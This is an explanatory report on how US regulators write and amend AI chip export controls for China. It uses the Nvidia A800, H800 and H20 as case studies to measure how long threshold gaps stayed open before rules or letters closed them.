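# How long regulators take to close gaps in AI chip export controls

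## How US chip export controls are changed, and how the delay is counted

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge to particular foreign places or people. The United States has controlled exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls in a body of rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS deals with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its stated fear, as GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* recounts, is that China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and spy. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.)

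A gap in the controls is any way for a buyer to obtain, without a licence, a capability that BIS meant to deny. For example, a manufacturer can design a chip that falls just short of the limit, or a Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country. Sales made through a gap are legal while it is open, so BIS has to change the rules to stop them. How effective the controls are depends a good deal on how long that takes.

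### When a chip needs a licence

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and a technical description. Advanced computing chips fall under entry 3A090, and the most powerful are in paragraph .a. An exporter compares a chip's specifications with the entry and then looks up the destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule that rewrote 3A090, requires a licence to export these chips to three groups of countries, except for some allies in those groups. One of the three, Country Group D:5, is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for D:5 countries.

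Licence requirements also depend on the buyer and the purpose. Exports to the foreign companies and other parties on BIS's Entity List need extra licences, sometimes for items far too weak to appear in 3A090. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the first chip rule, which requires a licence even for quite ordinary chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at double precision (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

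The EAR's "foreign direct product" rules extend the licence requirement to chips that a foreign factory makes with certain US technology, software or equipment. Without these rules, the controls would achieve little, because American companies have many of their AI chips made in Taiwan.

### Measuring a chip

The limits in 3A090 are numbers, and chip designers can read them as well as exporters can. The main one is total processing performance (TPP): a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In the notation of the October 2023 rule,

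TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the data sheet. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, so the exporter calculates a TPP for each and uses the highest. The rule ignores the second, doubled speed that data sheets often give for "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros.

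The other number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The only dies that count are logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced manufacturing. Without a density test, a buyer could get around a limit on TPP by linking many small, efficient chips.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, a data-centre chip, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, without sparsity. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the bit length gives 4,992 in both cases. At 64 bits the best speed is 19.5 trillion, which gives only 1,248. The highest result counts, so the A100's TPP is 4,992. Nvidia puts the die at 826 mm², all of it made in a 7-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, and 4,992 ÷ 826 is about 6.04.

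Paragraph .a of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 meets both tests. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The entry excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

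On a die of 826 mm², every data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more is covered by one of the two paragraphs of 3A090. Just under 2,400, the density is about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold, so 3A090 no longer covers the chip. The designer therefore knows exactly how much performance to remove, in this case a little over half. A chip is "compliant by design" if its maker sets its specifications just below a threshold so that it can be sold without a licence. The best-known early example is Nvidia's A800 of 2022, made to fit under the first version of 3A090. The formula also leaves out other things that matter for AI work, such as how fast a chip reads its memory. BIS (2026) still used TPP in January 2026, when it opened chips below a TPP of 21,000 to case-by-case licensing for China, but by then it had added a limit on memory bandwidth.

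### From a private letter to a proposed rule

BIS can act fastest by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that specified exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without publication. Nvidia and AMD received such letters about chips for China in late August 2022, about six weeks before BIS released a public rule. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one may continue to sell an equivalent product.

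Guidance can also appear quickly, usually as questions and answers on BIS's website. *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024), from the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, covers one batch about a procedure for clearing certain chips without a full licence. BIS explained that its approval applies only to the exporter who requested it, not to others shipping the same item. Because such answers clarify existing rules and cannot bring new chips under control, they close a gap only when it results from misreading a rule.

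Under BIS's procedure, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote and removes or changes entries by unanimous vote. BIS says that the committee reviews the list every year and that any member agency may propose a change in between. A listing binds every exporter that deals with the listed party. The list's weak point is that it works by name. When BIS announced a rule on affiliates in September 2025, it acknowledged that the list had until then covered only the companies it specifically named, and not others closely tied to them.

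If the gap is in the technical limits, or in which countries and uses they cover, BIS has to amend the EAR. It usually does this through an interim final rule, which binds everyone when it takes effect, and BIS takes public comment afterwards. The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 were both interim final rules. BIS can also issue a final rule without taking comments.

The slowest way to change the controls is a proposed rule. BIS publishes a draft, collects comments, answers them and issues a final text, and the draft isn't binding before that last step. When companies complained that BIS had stopped consulting them first, it replied that they were probably thinking of an earlier reform that moved items from the State Department's arms-export rules to the EAR. Those items were already controlled during the comment period, whereas chips that fall into a gap can be sold without a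 license until the final rule takes effect.

### What BIS may skip, and where the time goes

Most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and then normally wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from all three requirements. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, also removes export controls from the ordinary provisions under which courts review agency decisions. The President must still notify a Senate and a House committee in advance of any amendment to the EAR, and explain it. An older export law had a similar exemption, but its section of the Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also said that Congress wanted rules to be published in proposed form first wherever practicable. The corresponding section of the 2018 Act doesn't say this.

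The exemption speeds up loosening controls as much as tightening them. BIS suspended its affiliates rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension a year later. BIS filed the extension on 5 November 2026, and it took effect on 9 November. BIS said in the extension that it had not considered the comments received on the original rule.

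A compulsory comment period therefore does not explain why a gap stays open for a year. GAO described how the first chip rule was prepared. The National Security Council, the President's coordinating staff for security policy, supplied information in January 2022. BIS began work on the rule in the spring, drawing on chip specialists at the Energy Department and a technical committee of industry and government representatives. The White House budget office reviewed the draft and sent it to six other departments: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Although BIS considered the rule urgent, it released it on 7 October, about nine months after the council supplied the information.

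Technical work alone can be slow. The 2022 version of 3A090 measured chips in trillions of "operations" without defining an operation, and commenters pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS worked out the TPP formula with its technical committee while also answering 43 sets of comments on 78 topics. It probably could not have done this safely in a few weeks, because small drafting choices in such a formula determine which products stay on the market.

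BIS also consults partner governments, which adds another round of talks, held directly and through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member body that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Advanced chip production depends on a few suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and a US control on a machine does little if a foreign competitor is still allowed to sell the same machine.

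BIS does not always make the decision itself. BIS (2026) described its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Staffing may also matter. GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. An executive order gives BIS 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, but the 2018 Act's section on procedure sets no such deadline for amending a rule that has stopped working.

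### Counting the days

The life of a gap divides into three parts. **Noticing time** runs from the opening of the gap to the first documented official awareness or public report of it. **Decision time** runs from there to the issue of the measure that closes the gap, and **effect time** from the issue of that measure to the day it binds exporters. Together they make the **open interval**:

Open interval = noticing time + decision time + effect time

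In a hypothetical case, a company starts selling a chip just under the limit on 1 March 2030. A newspaper reports it on 30 April, so the noticing time is 60 days. BIS releases an interim final rule covering the chip on 26 December, which makes the decision time 240 days. The rule takes effect 30 days later, on 25 January 2031. The gap is open for 330 days in total, 270 of them after the newspaper report.

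The first boundary, between noticing and deciding, is the least certain. Officials may know of a gap for months before any document shows it, which makes the measured noticing time too long and the decision time too short by the same amount. The open interval is unaffected, so a claim about how long a gap lasted is more reliable than a claim that BIS was slow to notice it.

The last boundary, the day a rule binds, is much firmer, but it is not always the official effective date. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect on 16 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 31 January, so the later date counts. Effect time starts when BIS releases the text, because buyers can act as soon as they can read it. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, may not print it until some days later.

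The time between a rule's publication and its taking effect varies widely. In August 2025 BIS gave foreign chipmakers with factories in China 120 days from publication before they lost a licence exemption. The remote-access rule took effect much sooner, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Measure | Text released | Binding from | Effect time |
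|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | 7 October 2022 | 7 October 2022 | 0 days |
| First controls on AI chips | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | 14 days |
| Revised controls on AI chips | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 days |
| Rule on remote access to chips | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 3 days |

A day of effect time probably lets more exports through than a day of noticing time, because everyone knows the deadline by then. BIS told companies that wanted more time to prepare that a six-month wait in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

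### After the gap closes

Closing a gap stops new purchases, but it may not stop shipments already under way. The October 2022 rule, for example, let goods already on the dock or in transit continue until 7 November. Chips already delivered matter far more, because they keep working for years. The total delay before denial takes effect is therefore the time the gap was open, plus the time the buyer can rely on its existing chips, plus the time a shortage takes to do harm, for instance by delaying the training of a new AI system.

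Suppose the buyer in the invented case used its 330 days to stockpile a year's supply, and the shortage takes another six months to hurt it. The buyer then feels the control's effect in the summer of 2032, more than two years after the gap opened, although the gap was open for only about eleven months. The later two terms also depend on the length of the open interval, since a buyer with another month of legal sales can add to its stock. Official dates fix the open interval fairly closely, but the other two terms rest on much rougher estimates of what buyers bought and how fast they used it.

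## The A800 and H800, 2022 to 2023

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export two data-centre chips to China, the A100 and the newer H100. Nvidia made this public five days later in a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that AMD, a rival designer, had to stop shipping its top AI chip, the MI250, to China but could still sell the weaker MI100 there.

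Besides the two named chips, the letter covered any future chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both roughly matched or exceeded the A100's. Knowing this threshold, Nvidia's engineers could start designing a weaker version without waiting for the public rule.

### Two tests, and both had to be met

BIS released the public rule on 7 October 2022. In its original form, entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

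- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding together all inputs and outputs and leaving out the connections to ordinary working memory.
- Its processing performance, an earlier version of TPP, was 4,800 or more.

BIS gave two examples that meet the second condition, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. Both give a score of 4,800. The A100 scores 4,992, about 4% over that limit, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently based both limits on the A100.

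BIS did not explain in the rule why a chip had to meet both conditions. The most likely reason is that a fast link distinguishes chips built to work together in a data centre from powerful chips built for other uses, such as video games. But the rule did not cover a chip that failed either condition, and for the H100, slowing the link was much easier than cutting computing power. The H100 scores nearly 16,000, so Nvidia would have had to remove about 70% of its computing power to get below 4,800.

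| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Processing performance | Link to other chips | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Required |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Not required |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Required |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 400 GB/s | Not required |

The figure for the A800's link speed comes from a Chinese distributor's specification, and eeNews Europe said the chip otherwise appeared compatible with the A100. The H800's link speed was less certain at first because Nvidia declined to disclose it. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that it was about half the H100's, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China*. Data Center Dynamics guessed 300 gigabytes per second, but later data sheets list 400. Those data sheets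 also show that the H800 is much slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations but hardly at all for training AI.

BIS wrote the entry to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the fast link, so Nvidia could not sell an ordinary A100 with a software limit that customers could remove. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the rule's limit.

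### What a slower link costs

A large AI model is too big to train on one chip. Engineers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, and each chip repeatedly does some arithmetic, passes its results to the others and waits for theirs. A slower link lengthens only the waiting. If a chip spends a share w of each training step waiting for the link, and the link becomes r times slower, the step takes

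1 + w × (r − 1)

times as long. For the A800, r is 600 ÷ 400, or 1.5. A chip that had spent a tenth of its time waiting would need only 5% longer for the same work. For the H800, r is 900 ÷ 400, or 2.25, and the same chip would need 12.5% longer.

The formula is crude, because engineers can often have a chip calculate while its data are in transit, which hides part of the wait, but it gives about the right answer. *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), a Reuters story from May 2023 that ran in The Financial Express, reported that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks and thought it could double some costs. The formula gives that 10% to 30% range for chips that would otherwise have spent 8% to 24% of their time waiting for data.

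Nvidia slowed only the link between chips inside a server. The chip still does arithmetic and reads its own memory as fast as before, and the separate network between servers is unchanged. A model small enough to run on a single chip therefore loses no speed.

The H800 was a big improvement on the chips Chinese buyers already had. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, estimated in April 2023 that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest AI model from 11 days to four, Asia Financial reported. So the controls kept Chinese companies somewhat behind American ones but didn't stop them from getting faster hardware.

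### From the first sale to the new rule

Nvidia began selling the A800 in November 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics, after starting production in the third quarter. The first public report came on 8 November, when Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters story in which Nvidia confirmed that the chip existed and described it as an alternative to the A100 for customers in China. At least two large server makers were already offering it on their Chinese websites. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment.

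In March 2023 Nvidia disclosed the H800 and confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Intel also released a cut-down version of its Gaudi chip for the Chinese market.

BIS responded with an updated rule on 17 October 2023, 343 days after the Reuters story. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS said the updates were needed to "close loopholes" and keep the controls durable. The same day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A800 and H800, along with the A100, the H100 and several others.

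The rule was due to take effect on 17 November (the press release gave the 16th). BIS had allowed about 30 days because companies had complained that the 2022 rule left them no time to adjust. But on 23 October, two days before the Federal Register published the rule, the government told Nvidia that the controls already applied to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported this from a company filing.

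### Why BIS dropped one test and added another

By the autumn of 2023, BIS had a clear reason to drop the transfer test. It wrote that it had learned from press reports, public comments and intelligence that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". If a chip with a slow link trains a model nearly as well as one with a fast link, link speed is a poor way to decide which chips are dangerous. In reply to one comment, BIS said it was retaining the transfer rate, although the new entry contains no such test. That statement may be left over from an earlier draft.

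Deleting the test would have been enough to control the existing A800 and H800, but Nvidia could then have switched off about 4% of the A800's arithmetic units, bringing it just below the 4,800 threshold, and kept selling it. BIS therefore added paragraph .b to the entry to cover less powerful chips. An A800 reduced to 4,790 would have a performance density of 5.8 and fall under this paragraph. The exporter would then have to notify BIS before shipping it to China, and BIS would have 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

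The performance density threshold makes it harder to avoid the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If an A100 were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, and a buyer could order twice as many. But the die would also shrink by half, from 826 to 413 mm², so the density would still be about 6.04. That exceeds the threshold of 5.92, so paragraph .a would cover the half-chip as well. Splitting works only if each piece has a TPP below 1,600, such as a quarter of an A100 at 1,248. The buyer would then have to link four chips to replace one, which brings back the communication problem on a larger scale.

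The A800 has the same silicon as the A100, so it has the same TPP of 4,992 and the same density of 6.04. Either figure alone would have brought it under paragraph .a. The H800's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

Without the transfer test, the controls also covered a chip that BIS had less reason to worry about. Nvidia listed the RTX 4090, its top graphics card for gamers, as covered because its TPP is above 4,800, even though it has no fast link. BIS softened this by letting such consumer chips go to China after a notification. This drawback of a broader test probably explains why BIS had not started with one.

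In the same package, BIS introduced the headquarters test, which extended the controls to Chinese companies' purchases abroad. Rhodium Group, a research firm, summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother," because BIS would eventually restrict any powerful chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia nevertheless went on to design the H20 to fit under the new limits.

### What Chinese companies bought and did with the chips

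The best public figure for orders comes from late October 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the new rule might force Nvidia to cancel up to $5 billion of advanced chip orders from China. According to Fortune (2023), the Journal also reported that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the mid-November deadline. The $5 billion therefore mostly measures the orders that the rule stopped. There is no comparable figure for the chips Nvidia delivered to China in the preceding year.

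The notice of 23 October mattered because of the push to deliver early. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* pointed out that the United States typically gives companies a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered. With billions of dollars of chips on order, those weeks could have let through a large part of the following year's supply. The notice removed 25 of the 31 days. The government did not publicly give its reason, but it very likely wanted to limit these shipments.

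Buyers already had stocks of chips when the gap closed. In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough Nvidia chips to develop its Hunyuan AI model for "at least a couple more generations" (Fortune, 2023). Lau also said that Tencent would have to use its chips more efficiently and look for Chinese suppliers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the clearest account of what a buyer could do with these chips. Its technical report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, described training on 2,048 H800s. Training took about 2.79 million chip-hours, or around 57 days on a cluster of that size. V3 was competitive with the leading American models of the time.

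A good engineering team could largely work around the link restriction in the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's engineers also described coping with slow communication by limiting how many servers each piece of text visited on its way through the model, overlapping data transfers with calculation, and reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. Reserving those units gives up about 15% of the chip, though a cluster of H100s would need some of the same machinery. The slowest connection in DeepSeek's cluster was the ordinary network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, which Nvidia had not changed.

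Chips bought legally can still be used illegally. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that DeepSeek's cluster likely breached the 2022 rule's separate restrictions on Chinese supercomputers, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story published by Fidelity. If so, BIS had a second rule that should have stopped at least the largest clusters, and that rule failed too. An exporter can check a chip's specifications, but it may never learn how many chips the customer installs in one building.

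### Why it took a year

BIS has never directly explained why it took until October 2023. Its closest explanation was a reply to a commenter who wanted the controls reviewed regularly. BIS wrote that it had been reviewing them since the day it announced them, in light of public comments, its enforcement experience and discussions with allies. It had asked in the 2022 rule whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for chips, and it extended the comment deadline beyond 12 December 2022. It then worked with its technical advisers on the new formula.

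All this accounts for much of the year if BIS was aiming for a complete new rule. BIS also chose to release the chip limits together with new controls on chipmaking equipment, a longer list of countries and 13 additions to the Entity List. It could probably have finished the chip limits sooner on their own.

BIS could have stopped Nvidia from selling the A800 in November 2022 by sending a letter, as it had done with the A100. Lowenstein Sandler (2022), a law firm, traced the power behind the A100 letter to a section of the EAR on military end uses, which would have applied equally to the A800. The October 2022 rule had added a second such power, for supercomputers. Letters are also easy to adjust. The day after Nvidia disclosed the first one, it reported exemptions for developing the H100 and for shipping through its Hong Kong facility, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval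 for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). When the government wanted to stop A800 sales quickly in October 2023, it did so with a notice.

A second letter would have bound only Nvidia, leaving Intel free to sell its own cut-down chip. It would also have penalised Nvidia for complying with a limit that BIS had published a month earlier, and companies might have stopped trusting the published limits. These are reasons to prefer a rule, but they don't show that BIS was unable to act. For most of the 343 days, the government either did not think the A800 was a serious problem or had not agreed on what to do about it.

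### A mistake or a compromise

It is disputed what BIS intended by the original threshold. If it meant to allow chips like the A800, it had no mistake to correct in November 2022, and the year of inaction that followed may not count as a delay in closing a gap.

There is some evidence of a compromise. In the WIRED feature *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Alan Estevez, the administration's top export control official at the time, recalls that the White House pushed to restrict more items while the Commerce Department wanted a more tailored approach. He was discussing how to identify the products that posed a real risk, not the transfer test specifically. The May 2023 Reuters story described part of the strategy as avoiding a shock so great that Chinese companies would abandon American chips and redouble their efforts to build their own. On this view,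 selling China a somewhat slower chip was the intended result.

But BIS did not defend the A800 on those grounds in 2023. It wrote that it had "learned" how capable the uncontrolled chips were, and it called the result a loophole. A regulator deliberately trying to keep China a clear step behind would also have been unlikely to accept a performance loss of only 10% to 30% on some tasks. Nor would it have been likely to choose a test that treated the H800 as safer than the A100, since the H800 had more than three times the computing power.

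The most plausible reading is that officials did intend a compromise that spared weaker chips, but misjudged how much a slower link would weaken one. OpenAI then released ChatGPT three weeks after the first report of the A800. A loss of training speed that might have looked acceptable in the summer of 2022 mattered more once large technology companies were racing to train such models. BIS listed "recent technological developments" among its reasons for dropping the transfer test.

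### The open interval

The gap opened when Nvidia first sold the A800. The H800 used the same gap four months later, so it isn't counted separately, although its licence-free sales lasted only about seven months, from its disclosure to the gap's closure. The available reports date the first A800 sale only to November 2022, so the noticing time is given as a one-week range.

| Part | From | To | Length |
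|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing time | First sale, November 2022 | Reuters story, 8 November 2022 | 0 to 7 days |
| Decision time | Reuters story, 8 November 2022 | Rule released, 17 October 2023 | 343 days |
| Effect time for Nvidia | Rule released, 17 October 2023 | Notice to Nvidia, 23 October 2023 | 6 days |
| Effect time under the rule | Rule released, 17 October 2023 | Effective date, 17 November 2023 | 31 days |

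The open interval for Nvidia's chips was therefore 349 to 356 days. Without the notice, it would have been 374 to 381 days. In both cases, decision time makes up at least 90% of the total, and officials may still have considered the A800 acceptable to sell for part of that time.

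## The H20, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's response to the October 2023 rule became public on 9 November, 23 days after BIS released the rule. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and reported that Nvidia already had samples. The H20, a cut-down H100, was the important one for large AI models.

### Just under the limits

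The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368. The chip uses the H100's die, which measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

| Limit in 3A090 | Threshold | H20 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
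| Paragraph .a, TPP | 4,800 | 2,368 | 51% below |
| Paragraph .a, density (if TPP is at least 1,600) | 5.92 | 2.91 | 51% below |
| Paragraph .b, TPP (if density is at least 1.6) | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% below |
| Paragraph .b, density (if TPP is at least 1,600) | 3.2 | 2.91 | 9% below |

Chiao calculated in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* that a TPP of 2,400 corresponds to 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Nvidia set the H20 at 148 trillion.

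The density limit also shaped the chip. The H20 uses only 78 of its die's 144 processing units. A smaller die would have cost less to make, but BIS divides TPP by the die's whole area, including unused circuits, so the H20's TPP of 2,368 would have reached the 3.2 limit on any die smaller than 740 mm². Keeping the large die also spared Nvidia the work of designing a new one.

Because BIS had just dropped its test of link speed, Nvidia could also restore the fast connection it had removed from the A800 and H800. The H20 exchanges data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100.

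### Memory bandwidth

Neither TPP nor density measures memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its working memory. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* put the H100 at 3.6, while Nvidia's comparison of the H100 with the later H200 implies about 3.4. By either figure, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence even though the chip had more memory bandwidth than the restricted H100.

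Bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. It also has to do the arithmetic, about two operations per parameter for each user:

Reading time = model size ÷ memory bandwidth

Arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × number of users ÷ operations per second

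The chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, which makes 70 gigabytes, and assume 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100:

| Time per token | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model | 17.5 ms | 20.6 ms |
| Arithmetic for one user | 0.5 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Arithmetic for 100 users at once | 47 ms | 7 ms |

For a single user, reading the parameters takes far longer than arithmetic, and the H20 is about 18% faster than the H100, close to the "over 20%" that Patel and colleagues gave for inference. With 100 users, the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck, and the H100 is more than twice as fast. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users in this example. The calculation leaves out the stored conversation, which the chip must also reread for each user.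 This rereading favors the H20 when the text is long. So the H20 beats the H100 at inference only for some uses.

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so its arithmetic speed nearly always limits how fast training runs. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to replace one H100 for training.

BIS had written the 2023 thresholds with training in mind, and by that standard the H20 was a weak chip. The standard became less useful during 2024. In September, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that improves its answers by generating a lot of text before it replies. Developers also began to rely on inference during training, by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. This made chips that were good at generating text useful for building models as well as running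 them.

### Raimondo's warning

On 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at a defence forum in California with chip executives in the audience. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*; Fierce Sensors, *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*). She singled out Nvidia and complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, the price of a few fighter jets.

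The H20 had been public for three weeks at the time of the speech. Nvidia responded that it was following the government's "clear guidelines", according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* (2023). The government placed the H20 under export controls 494 days after the speech.

Raimondo's condition that a chip "enable" AI may explain more of the wait than money does. Officials who thought of AI mainly as training could have decided that the H20 didn't really enable it. Money doesn't explain the wait, because sending Nvidia a letter would have cost almost nothing.

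Nvidia planned to launch the H20 on 16 November 2023 but postponed it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) put mass production in the second quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* called the H20 a "massive downgrade" and described the Ascend 910B, made by the Chinese company Huawei, as surprisingly competitive. Nvidia was asking $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20, while the Ascend cost about $17,000.

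BIS amended its chip controls once in December 2024 and twice in January 2025, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, and the H20 stayed outside the licence requirement each time. BIS clearly understood by December that memory bandwidth mattered for AI, because that month's rule restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. The rule did not restrict the same memory already attached to a chip.

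### For and against control in early 2025

Demand rose sharply once Chinese companies began to run DeepSeek's models. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the orders came to about 1.3 million chips and projected that they would more than double China's stock.

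It made several arguments for stopping the sale. Inference had become central to developing new models. Huawei's best chip, the 910C, reached only about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and Huawei lacked the parts to make enough of them. Nvidia could not meet demand elsewhere, so every H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American or allied buyer.

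The institute also argued that the order was probably already illegal under the restriction on supercomputers in China. At 74 trillion single-precision operations per second per chip, about 2,700 H20s reach the limit of 200 petaflops. The institute estimated that they fit in some 15,000 cubic feet, well within the 41,600 cubic feet that the rule uses to define a supercomputer. To comply, the three buyers would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 separate clusters. However, the 74 trillion figure is for a shortened number format. At the H20's full single-precision speed of 44 trillion, it takes about 4,500 chips to reach the limit, and the buyers would have needed around 290 clusters. The conclusion still holds, because companies that want to train large models have no reason to build hundreds of small clusters.

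Nvidia argued that further controls would stifle competition and could erode American competitiveness, according to NBC Miami. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that about half of the world's AI researchers are from China and that many of them work in American laboratories. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but its point about competition didn't depend on that, because a Chinese company that can't buy an H20 has more reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve.

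After taking office in January, Trump administration officials discussed tighter limits, and a rule covering the H20 was reportedly ready. On 9 April, NPR reported that the administration had backed off after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club.

### The April 2025 letter

That same day the government informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed it the next day. Between the letter and the disclosure, the Institute for Progress was urging BIS to send such a letter, unaware that one existed.

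The requirement applies to exports to China, Hong Kong, Macau and the other D:5 countries, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. It covers the H20 and, as Nvidia describes it, any other circuit that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The letter therefore controlled memory bandwidth, which BIS had never measured, and link bandwidth, which it had stopped measuring in 2023. Fidelity reported that the Commerce Department confirmed that AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips also needed licences.

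Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but the final figure was $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. On the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in May 2025, the company complained that it had received no grace period for a chip with no market outside China.

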